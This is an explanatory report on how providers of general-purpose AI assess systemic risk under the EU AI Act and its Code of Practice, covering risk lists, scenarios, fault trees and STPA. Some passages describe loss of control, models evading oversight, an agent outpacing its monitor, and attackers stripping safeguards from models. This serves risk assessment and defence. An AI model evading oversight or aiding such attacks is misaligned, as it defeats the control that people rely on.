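# Identifying and assessing systemic risks from general-purpose AI: what a credible process requires

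## What a systemic risk assessment is and who must do one

A systemic risk assessment is an investigation in which the developer of a general-purpose AI model works out which large-scale harms the model could cause, how likely and severe they are, and whether the risk is low enough to release the model. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. The European Union's AI Act has required such an assessment since 2 August 2025 from companies that place the most advanced models on the market. According to the European Commission, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by that date in 2025.

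Some harms can be foreseen only by examining the model itself, across its full range of abilities, rather than just the products made from it. The same model may run inside a homework helper, a hospital's letter-writing tool, a programming assistant and thousands of other products. The maker of the homework helper can check whether it gives children wrong answers, but has little means of finding out whether the underlying model could help an attacker break into a power company's network, and not much reason to look.

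Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) compares a general-purpose model to a jet engine that builders can fit to civilian or military machines. It likens an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk because of its use, such as one for credit scoring, to a finished aircraft. The article's example of a general-purpose model is Claude Mythos, from the AI company Anthropic. The model's ability to find and exploit security holes seems to come from a broader skill at understanding and changing complex software, so it did not depend on anyone building a hacking product. Anthropic restricted access to selected partners, partly to reduce the risk of misuse.

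### The legal definition

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that meets three conditions: it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", it has a significant impact on the Union market, and it can spread at scale across the value chain.

Under point 64, a model has high-impact capabilities if it can do at least as much as the leading models of the day have been shown to do. Models far behind the frontier can write students' essays for them, so this risk is hardly specific to the most advanced models, though it is a real problem for schools. The standard also rises as the leading models improve. An ability that once counted as high-impact can become ordinary, and on a literal reading the risk attached to it could drop out of the definition even though the harm has not shrunk.

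The condition that a risk must have a significant impact on the Union market covers more than commercial effects. A risk can meet it through the model's reach, or through harmful effects on society as a whole, on fundamental rights, or on public health, safety or security. These effects may have occurred already or may only be "reasonably foreseeable". Because foreseeable effects count, a provider cannot wait for harm to occur before it starts its assessment.

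A fault in a model, unlike a fault in a product, can spread across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build on the model to the people who use the results. If a shop writes bad instructions for its own chatbot, the damage mostly stays with that shop's customers. But a dangerous ability in the underlying model could be present in every product that uses it.

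Recital 110 of the Act's preamble, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, gives examples of systemic risks: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal or false content. Under the recital, these risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and they can arise at any point in its life, including during development, before any customer has access.

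### Which models and which companies

The European Commission's text of *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can come under these rules. Either it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

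In practice, whether a model is covered depends mostly on how much computation was used to train it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 (a one followed by twenty-five zeros) floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic on the kind of number computers use for fractions. Providers can estimate the total before training ends, and Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces as *Art. 52 AI Act*, relies on this by requiring them to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will meet it.

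A provider can contest the presumption by demonstrating, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A provider whose model the Commission has designated can also request a reassessment, but it must wait at least six months after the designation and give new, detailed and objective reasons (European Commission, *Article 52*).

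The threshold's weakness is that it is fixed, while the definition it serves is relative to the frontier. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) counted GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, among the models above the threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties raised the problem in a statement that the Future of Life Institute carries with its *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the guidance for about 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, from April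 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months and reported that the Commission had still not committed to changing it.

The figure has not changed so far. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, altered neither the definition of systemic risk nor Articles 51 to 55. A company some way behind the leaders may therefore have to do a full assessment of a model that lacks high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them, unless it rebuts the presumption that the model has them.

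The provider must do the assessment. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free. This includes providers outside Europe. Placing a model on the market includes offering it through a programming interface, as a download or through a cloud service, and building it into an app. The European Commission also counts some internal uses, such as processes essential to a service that the company sells to others. A business that adjusts an existing model does not always become the provider of a new one.

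### What Article 55 demands

Article 55 adds four duties to those that apply to every general-purpose model. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, along with their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. It must also have adequate cybersecurity to protect the model and its physical equipment against theft and tampering.

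These duties are broadly worded. The evaluation must follow protocols "reflecting the state of the art", but that phrase doesn't specify how many tests a company must run, how hard to push the model, or what to conclude from a given score. CSET likewise says it is unclear what the duty to "assess and mitigate" means in practice.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. By the Commission's count, three rounds of consultation drew more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions. The full document has three chapters. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, and "the Code" means that chapter from here on.

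The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but it is somewhat unclear how much certainty they gain. Under *Article 55*, the "presumption of conformity" that CSET attributes to the Code belongs to European harmonised standards. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues themselves state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory that follows the procedure may still have to defend its substance.

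Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on it. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies carry out these assessments, because a company can sign without having a model with systemic risk.

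Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter. In a statement reported in Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*, it called the rest "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

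The Commission answers that the Code creates no obligations and only describes one way to meet existing ones. Both positions have some merit. Any concrete reading of a duty as general as "assess and mitigate" will include steps that the Act does not spell out, and whether a particular step goes too far can only be argued measure by measure. A company that refuses the Code is still bound by Article 55. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports.

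### The assessment cycle

Under the Code, a provider first writes a Framework, a standing document on how it assesses and limits systemic risk, including its criteria for judging a risk acceptable. It then follows four steps for each model. First, it identifies the systemic risks that stem from the model, including four that every signatory must examine. Second, it analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, tracing how harm could occur, and estimating probability and severity. Third, it compares the results with its criteria to decide whether the risks are acceptable. Fourth, if they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process, since a safeguard that closes one path to harm may leave another open or fail under attack. The provider reports this work to the AI Office in a Model Report, which must also give its reasons for going ahead.

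At a minimum, the provider must complete a full round of assessment before placing the model on the market. It must do another when later developments undermine the earlier conclusion. CSET gives the example of a significant update to the model. The provider can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

Between full rounds of assessment, the provider needs to run only lighter tests, which may be automated and are exempt from the Code's quality requirements for full testing. It runs them at trigger points that it has set and justified in its Framework, such as a date, an amount of training computation, a new stage of development, or the opening of the model to more users. If these tests or reports from actual use reveal something worrying, the provider must widen the assessment or start a full round. This saves a good deal of effort, but it makes the choice of triggers important,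 because a change that sets off no trigger may go unexamined until monitoring or an incident reveals it.

### Hazard, risk and the three things a test can be about

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a large dog in a family's garden. The risk depends on how likely the dog is to hurt someone and how bad the injury would be. Point 2 of Article 3 of the Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It does not specify how to combine them. The usual method is to multiply the two, but this can give a near-certain scratch the same weight as a very rare death, which few parents would accept.

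The dog's capability is what it can do, such as bite through a coat sleeve. Its propensity is what it tends to do, such as snap when a stranger startles it. Its affordances are what its surroundings let it do, which depend on the height of the fence and whether the gate is open. A placid dog with powerful jaws behind a good fence is a serious hazard but a small risk. The risk changes when a child starts coming into the garden, even though the dog hasn't changed.

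One capability of an AI model might be finding a flaw in a bank's software. CSET gives a tendency to hallucinate (produce false statements with apparent confidence) as an example of a propensity, and the degree of human oversight as an example of an affordance. A model that can only return text to a person has fewer affordances than the same model with internet access and permission to run programs. Each of the three needs separate evidence, because a test of what a model can do does not show how often it would do so in ordinary use, and a test without tools may reveal little about the product customers will get.

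### A test for every step

The provider that assesses a model also profits from releasing it, and it chooses its own level of acceptable risk. CSET considers it critical that the provider set this level beforehand, because it then cannot adjust the level to suit a launch. This constrains the provider, but it could still set the level so high that no plausible result would reach it, or choose tests too weak to detect the problem.

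It makes sense to ask of each part of the process whether an informed outsider could see from the record why the conclusion follows, and whether the result could have stopped a release. Suppose a provider reports that its model answered 40 per cent of a set of dangerous biology questions correctly and concludes that the risk is acceptable. An outsider would need to know what score the provider had set in advance as too high, why that score indicates danger, and how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. The outsider would also need to know whether any score would have changed the decision, because otherwise the test had no part in it.

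## Drawing up the list of risks

A full assessment begins by identifying the model's systemic risks and listing them. Every later step is based on this list, so a risk missing from it, however large, cannot affect the decision to release the model.

### Two routes onto the list

In Measure 2.1 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues give a risk two ways onto the list. Four specified risks go on it for every model:

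- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps someone carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials, for instance by making up for skills that the person lacks.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
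- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort, as part of a strategy, what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

A provider must examine the chemical risk even if it considers its model useless to a chemist, although it may then report that the risk is low.

The provider must determine whether any other risk is systemic before adding it to the list. It first compiles candidates from five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, harm to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It must also consider published research, serious incidents and near misses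 involving its own and similar models, and any relevant information shared by the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel. It then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate and keeps those it finds systemic.

How a risk got onto the list still affects how the provider sets its limits. For the four specified risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do. For a risk that came through the filter, it may use other criteria if tiers do not suit. This is sensible for a harm like discrimination, which may not rise in clear steps with capability, but it also gives the provider more freedom to choose a standard that its model already meets.

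### What the filter examines

To count as systemic under the Act, a candidate risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact and be able to spread across the value chain. The Code calls these three conditions essential characteristics. It also lists six contributing characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility, that inform the decision, but it does not weight them or set a minimum score.

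The provider also looks at where the risk comes from. Samwald and colleagues list 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances as possible sources, and they treat the lists as open to additions. The capabilities include persuading people, planning over long periods and evading human oversight. The propensities include discriminatory bias and hallucination. The last group covers the model's tools, the way the provider releases it, and outside circumstances such as the number of users and how vulnerable their surroundings are. Tracing a risk to its sources gives the provider something to test or change. For example, a model's ability to persuade strangers is much easier to test for than "harm to democracy".

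### Harm to mental health as a test case

Suppose a provider is considering whether to list the risk that a chatbot encourages false or self-destructive beliefs in people in distress who talk to it for months. The sources of this risk are fairly easy to name and include the model's ability to persuade, its tendency to produce false statements, the number of users, and the lack of human oversight of the conversations. The contributing characteristics are mixed.

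| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | The mental health candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with the model's capabilities or may emerge at the frontier | Arguable: a better model may be more persuasive, but it may also notice distress sooner |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | Yes |
| High velocity | Harm can arrive faster than safeguards | Mostly no, since the harm builds up over months |
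| Compounding or cascading | The risk can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions | Unclear |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Repair would take extraordinary effort, or is impossible | Yes for a death, less clearly for dependence |
| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | Mostly no, since the harm comes from many separate conversations |

One essential characteristic, that the risk can spread across the value chain, is easy to show because other companies can build the same model into companion apps, tutoring programs and customer service. Significant impact is harder to show because, although effects on public health count, the Code does not specify how many people must suffer, or how badly.

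Specificity is the hardest criterion to apply. A much weaker chatbot can also agree with a user who is wrong about everything. If the harm comes only from that agreement, it isn't specific to the most advanced models, and the provider can drop the candidate risk. But the provider could also reason that people confide in a chatbot for months only because it speaks fluently, remembers them and argues well, and that these are the abilities of an advanced model.

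The result therefore depends heavily on how the provider words the candidate risk. "Bad advice from chatbots" would probably fail, while "sustained personal influence over vulnerable users" has a fair chance of passing. The second wording is close to harmful manipulation, which the provider must examine anyway. But the Code describes that risk as strategic influence over large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, which doesn't fit the case of a lonely user with an over-agreeable chatbot well.

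The provider could narrow the disagreement by running the same simulated conversations with its new model and with one from two years earlier. If both models encouraged the user equally, the claim of specificity would look weak. If the new model encouraged the user far more effectively, the provider would struggle to justify leaving the risk out. Without such a comparison, two honest providers can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, and dropping the candidate risk saves a provider a lot of work.

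The Model Report must describe how the provider identified its risks. The Code does not expressly require the provider to list each candidate risk it rejected and the reason, although an outsider would need both to judge whether the provider screened risks well.

### From six mandatory risks to four

The mandatory list was longer at first. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six risks, including large-scale discrimination. The draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank.

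| Version | Risks on the mandatory list | Treatment of other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Providers may identify more |
| Second draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Providers must consider further risks, including those to infrastructure and privacy |
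| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Providers consider an optional list, which now includes discrimination |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Providers compile candidates from five types of risk and filter them |

The second draft removed the separate entry for automated AI research and moved the topic under loss of human oversight. Under loss of control, the final text mentions models that autonomously create or improve AI. Discrimination, by contrast, is no longer on the mandatory list.

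The experts also changed how they asked providers to look for other risks. For the second draft, they had chosen risks partly on practical grounds, considering whether major international documents recognised a risk, whether a provider could assess it, and whether anyone had already done so. A newly discovered risk could fail all three tests, so it helps that the final filter omits them. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) referred to "selecting" risks significant enough for further work, while the final text refers to identifying them and sets out the steps. A threat to privacy or equal treatment can now receive the full analysis if the provider finds it systemic.

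### The dispute over the list

The drafters made harms to rights optional on the grounds that other laws deal with them better. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, goes through those laws one at a time. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished systems. If a company builds a general-purpose model into a product that falls outside the Act's high-risk classes, the Act may offer no further protection. If the product is high-risk, its maker has to deal only with risks that it can reduce through design or by supplying technical information, which may exclude bias in the underlying model.

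The other laws leave gaps too. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to rights. The Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies, requires no such assessment. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data, and CDT notes that regulators leave companies to work out which protective measures they need. These gaps are the strongest part of the civil-society case because they show how a harm can go unaddressed by every law that supposedly covers it.

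CDT's argument that identification should not depend strictly on a model's novel capabilities is weaker. The Act's definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and a code of practice cannot remove that condition, even though Recital 110 says that risks grow with reach as well as capability. CDT has a better factual argument, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but could still be more prejudiced against it. That is a good reason to put discrimination through the filter, though it does not show how many people would lose a job or a loan as a result.

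The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, also warned that the third draft was moving away from protecting fundamental rights.

Companies wanted a shorter and more definite list. In April 2025, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the federal government a paper titled *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). Microsoft argued that the list should contain only risks that a provider can assess by examining the model. In its view, manipulation depends mostly on the product's features, its setting and the choices of the company that runs it. The Act also bans certain manipulative AI systems. Microsoft therefore asked the drafters to make this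 risk optional.

*How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on the technology policy blog Disruptive Competition Project, makes a similar complaint about the breadth of "harmful manipulation" and adds that providers cannot see how other companies use their models. This is a real difficulty, because a provider can measure how well its model persuades volunteers but not the effect of a future political campaign that uses a product the provider has never seen.

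The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, answered this kind of objection with a comparison to cars. Regulators set safety standards for an engine so that they do not have to certify every vehicle built around it. The comparison works for faults in the engine itself, but less well for those caused by the driver. Microsoft's test would also be hard to apply only to manipulation, since the damage from a cyberattack depends on the attacker's tools and the victim's defences as well as on the model. The final text kept manipulation mandatory but linked it to significantly enhanced capabilities for persuasion, deception and personal targeting, which partly addresses the complaint.

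Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, raised a different objection in *EU AI Act* (2025). It accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk with plausible scenarios that developers could measure. But it argued that the other three risks lacked an established scientific consensus, so a small developer could not prove it had examined them properly, while a rich company could always produce some loosely related tests. Hugging Face suggested moving these three to the optional list, at least until the next review in two years.

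The worry about cost is fair, particularly if the rules cover many more companies than the drafters expected. But the scientific part of the argument was based on the models of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle. Providers should consider trends in adoption and development when they identify risks that the science cannot yet fully assess. If they waited for consensus, they would leave new risks off the list while those risks were least understood.

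### Finding risks that nobody has listed

A provider that only works through the examples in the Code will find the risks the drafters had already thought of. The Code offers several ways of looking further. It places most of them under the analysis of risks already on the list, but it also tells the provider to use such information when compiling candidates. A provider could easily leave this research until after it has settled the list, and it would then mainly learn more about the risks it already knows.

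Published research is the obvious place to begin. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 86 papers selected from 1,781 documents and identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 contributing sources. Comparing these 13 categories with the Code's four specified risks exaggerates the Code's gaps, because the number of categories depends on how finely they are divided, and the Code's five types of risk cover much more than its mandatory list of four.

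A review of this kind keeps a provider from overlooking what researchers already know, but it cannot include harms that nobody has published on, and publication takes time. Uuk and colleagues call their taxonomy a snapshot of the literature. They also list gaps in knowledge and difficulty in recognising harm among the main sources of systemic risk, which is a reason to expect any list, including theirs, to be incomplete.

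Incident databases record harms that have happened, including some that no theorist predicted. They work best when the damage is sudden and somebody can connect it to an AI system. A hospital will notice an attack that disables its computers, but a thousand people who are each offered a slightly worse loan probably won't notice the harm. Databases also can't include catastrophes that have yet to occur. Near misses fill part of this gap because they show how something could have gone wrong, and nobody has to be harmed first. Microsoft wanted reporting of near misses to be voluntary, which would have spared companies a vaguely defined duty but also produced less of this evidence.

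Expert panels can consider disasters that have not happened yet. Their weakness is that the organisers choose the experts and, often, the questions. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures for reducing risk. Between 70 and 91 per cent, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. Such a survey shows how specialists rate the items put to them. To find missing risks, the organisers would have to ask the experts to write their own lists before seeing anyone else's, and invite people from outside the usual fields, such as a nurse, a benefits adviser or a bank's fraud investigator.

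People affected by a model may notice things that experts do not. The Code suggests interviews, surveys and community consultations, including with vulnerable groups. A teenager may know that friends are using a chatbot to write cruel messages long before a researcher studies it. But people can only report what they can see. An applicant rejected by an employer's software usually doesn't know how it treated other applicants, and a community meeting will reveal little about whether a model can design a toxin. Consultation is also only one of the methods the Code offers, so a provider may choose others.

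In open-ended testing, testers explore the model without fixed questions or a single correct answer, to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of its abilities. The Code requires this in addition to planned tests. It can reveal an ability the provider never intended, but it tends to miss harms that appear only after months of use or among millions of people. It is also part of the analysis of a risk already identified, so if a cyber test reveals a surprise unrelated to hacking, the finding helps only if someone uses it to update the list of risks.

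Companies that write their own lists of risks may leave out those that come from their own products. According to CDT, an early analysis of the first risk reports under the Digital Services Act warned that platforms had concentrated on risks created by their users and neglected those from the design of their services, including their algorithms. AI providers have the same reason as the platforms to prefer that emphasis. CDT also pointed out that the third draft required outside assessors to examine only the risks the provider had identified, and did not require them to look for any it had missed.

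A provider could get a rough idea of how many risks it has missed by borrowing a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Similarly, two teams would list risks without talking to each other. Suppose one finds 20 risks, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's risks. If it has also found half of all risks, there are about 30 in total (20 × 15 ÷ 10). Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five that neither has noticed.

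The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. Two teams from the same company who have read the same papers will tend to find the same risks and miss the same ones. Their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, so the estimate of how many risks both teams missed will be too low. The provider would do better to recruit the second team from outside and not show them its own list until they have finished.

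## Describing how the harm would come about

"Cyber offence" is too broad a category to test a model for directly. It covers both a criminal gang that locks a company's files for ransom and a foreign intelligence service that shuts down a power station, and the two need very different help from a model. A provider that reports its model's score on a set of programming puzzles as its cyber risk is assuming that the ability to solve them could lead to damage, and outsiders cannot check that assumption until somebody writes down how the damage would come about.

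The Code requires the provider to write risk scenarios for each risk on its list (Measure 2.2) and to use them to model the risk by setting out the pathways by which harm could occur (Measure 3.3). Samwald and colleagues define a scenario only as one in which a systemic risk might materialise, so providers must look elsewhere for what it should contain.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller answer. A well-formed scenario includes the initial hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow in causal order, the points where a safeguard could work or fail, and the final harm. Most of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. For deliberate misuse, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by their colleagues Murray, Barrett and others (2025), also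 specifies the attacker, the target and the type of attack. It describes attackers on a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the most capable states, that comes from the research organisation RAND.

The scenario should also say how the attacker reaches the model. An attacker using a hosted chatbot has to get past the provider's filters and may lose the account, while one who has downloaded a model can strip out its safeguards unnoticed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities. That is a reasonable worst case, but scenarios built on it cannot show how much a provider's safeguards reduce the risk, because they assume the safeguards have already failed.

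### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

Engineers in other industries have long drawn pathways of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from the harm and works backwards. Suppose a hospital has to turn patients away because its computers are down. The analyst writes this at the top and identifies what would have to happen to cause it. Perhaps attackers must disable the patient records and the hospital must also be unable to restore them quickly, so the analyst joins these two conditions with AND. The attackers could get in by deceiving an employee or through a software fault, which are joined with OR because either is enough. The analyst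 needs one unwanted outcome and a good knowledge of the system, and can then find the smallest combinations of failures that would produce the outcome. If one failure appears in every combination, preventing it blocks them all.

An event tree runs forwards from a single starting event, such as attackers getting hold of a hospital employee's password. It branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. In this example, the branches are whether the hospital notices the intrusion, whether it isolates the affected computers in time, and whether its backups work. These three branches give up to eight outcomes, from an afternoon's work for the IT department to weeks without patient records.

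A bow-tie diagram joins the two around a central event, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and safeguards marked on each path. It mainly helps readers spot paths that have no safeguard. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the central event is that a human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent. The safeguards on the left include red-teaming and limits on computing power, and those on the right include internationally coordinated shutdown plans. The diagram does not show whether any of these safeguards would work.

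These methods suit a reactor better than a language model. An engineer can list most of the ways a valve fails, but language models operate in open-ended settings and, as Jackson and colleagues point out, can fail in ways that hide the error. Analysts can also easily treat the branches as independent when a single cause, such as a stolen administrator account, could defeat several safeguards at once.

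### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

SaferAI's cyber work is the most detailed published application of these ideas to AI models. The first two of the method's six steps choose and build the scenarios, and the other four quantify them. Murray and colleagues' method paper uses categories of attacker, target and attack that give 560 possible combinations. The researchers narrowed these down by looking at which attacks have been common, which are realistic and where AI is likely to help most.

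The cyber study produced nine scenarios, ranging from phishing (deceptive messages) by hobbyists to espionage by states. In two pairs, the scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on better-defended targets.

Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the proportion in which it does help is weak evidence of how often AI helps in cyberattacks generally. According to the method paper, the method is also biased towards attacks that are already common, but this is acceptable because new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That justification gets weaker the longer a provider relies on the same scenarios.

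The researchers also had to decide how finely to divide each attack. Narrow steps are easier for an expert to judge and to match to a test, since most tests measure narrow skills. But a chain of narrow steps leaves out routes that nobody thought of. Experts who judge each step separately may also imagine different attacks, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. SaferAI's rule is to stop dividing once an expert can estimate a step, and to leave out steps the attack can succeed without.

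The researchers took the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. They decided against drawing a full tree of attacks on one typical network because no single network represents the rest, data on particular set-ups is scarce, and experts would have had to make an impractical number of estimates.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, so the structure of their scenarios is more useful for now. Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. A provider that traces only a single attack from start to finish would miss the first two, even though much of a model's harm could come from making attacks easy enough to try every day.

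### A low-skilled group attacks a hospital network

In one scenario, a few people with little technical training, a small budget and no inside help try to extort a ransom from a regional hospital with ordinary defences. They use a commercial chatbot with its safeguards switched on. SaferAI's study measures harm in dollars, though it notes that attacks can kill people. For a hospital, it makes sense to also count days of cancelled treatment and patients hurt by delay, because postponing an operation may cost little money but seriously harm the patient.

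In SaferAI's nine scenarios, attackers at the two lowest levels deceive people or steal data, and attacks with ransomware (software that locks the victim's files) begin at the third level. So the question is whether the chatbot helps this group reach a level it otherwise could not.

| Step | What stands in the way | Evidence that would show whether the model changes the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The group decides to attack and prepares | Lack of skill, fear of arrest, the chatbot's refusals | Police and security-industry reports on how many such groups exist and how often they try, before and after capable models appeared; the provider's records of accounts it closed for misuse |
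| 2. It gets into the network | Staff training, login checks, software updates | A controlled trial in which low-skilled volunteers attempt this step against a mock hospital, half of them with the model and half with only their usual tools |
| 3. It reaches the systems that the hospital depends on | Barriers between systems, staff who watch for intruders | The same comparison on a simulated network with active defenders, with the provider's safeguards on and then off |
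| 4. It disrupts care | Backups, paper procedures, help from neighbouring hospitals | Records of how long hospitals took to recover from past attacks; exercises that show whether a faster attack leaves staff too little time to respond |

The provider should first look for the step at which such groups usually fail. If they often get into a network but no further, a model that writes better deceptive e-mails changes little, and most of the testing should go to step 3. Murray and colleagues describe a study in which Rodriguez and colleagues looked for such bottlenecks, drawing on more than 12,000 real incidents. The study counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the attack's total resources.

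Some of the evidence in the table is hard to get. SaferAI found no suitable standard test of skill at deceiving people, so for steps that involve deception it extrapolated from tests of technical hacking skill. Incident records are also sparse, and Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will get harder to tell how well they would have done without it, and trials with volunteers may then be the only way to find out.

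Step 4 depends mostly on the hospital. Whether the attack disrupts the hospital for a day or a month may depend on whether its backups work, which a provider can't learn by testing its model. The provider has to get this part of the scenario from hospitals and incident investigators, and say how uncertain it is.

The steps are also linked, because an AI model that is good at one is likely to be good at the next. These links matter even before anyone assigns probabilities to the steps. Most current risk models leave them out because the number of pairs rises quickly, from ten pairs for five quantities to 45 for ten.

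### Loss of control

An attack chain starts with somebody who wants to do harm, but loss of control may happen without such a person. There are also no comparable past cases for estimating how often it happens. SaferAI's method compares the risk with AI to the risk without it, but loss of control over AI cannot happen without AI.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the question of who or what is supposed to keep a system within safe limits. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages. First, the analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, the analyst diagrams the control structure, showing the people, teams and programs that give instructions and the processes they control. Third, the analyst asks how each instruction could become unsafe, and fourth, works out what could cause that.

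*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes failing to act when necessary, acting when unnecessary, acting at the wrong time and acting for the wrong duration. For example, an employee supervising an AI agent that maintains a company's servers might fail to pause the agent, pause it halfway through a vital repair, pause it too late, or let it resume too soon.

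Harm can also occur when every component works as designed. Suppose the monitoring program sends a report every ten minutes and the employee reads each one immediately. If the agent can delete the company's records in two minutes, the employee may still be too late. A fault tree might miss this because no component has failed.

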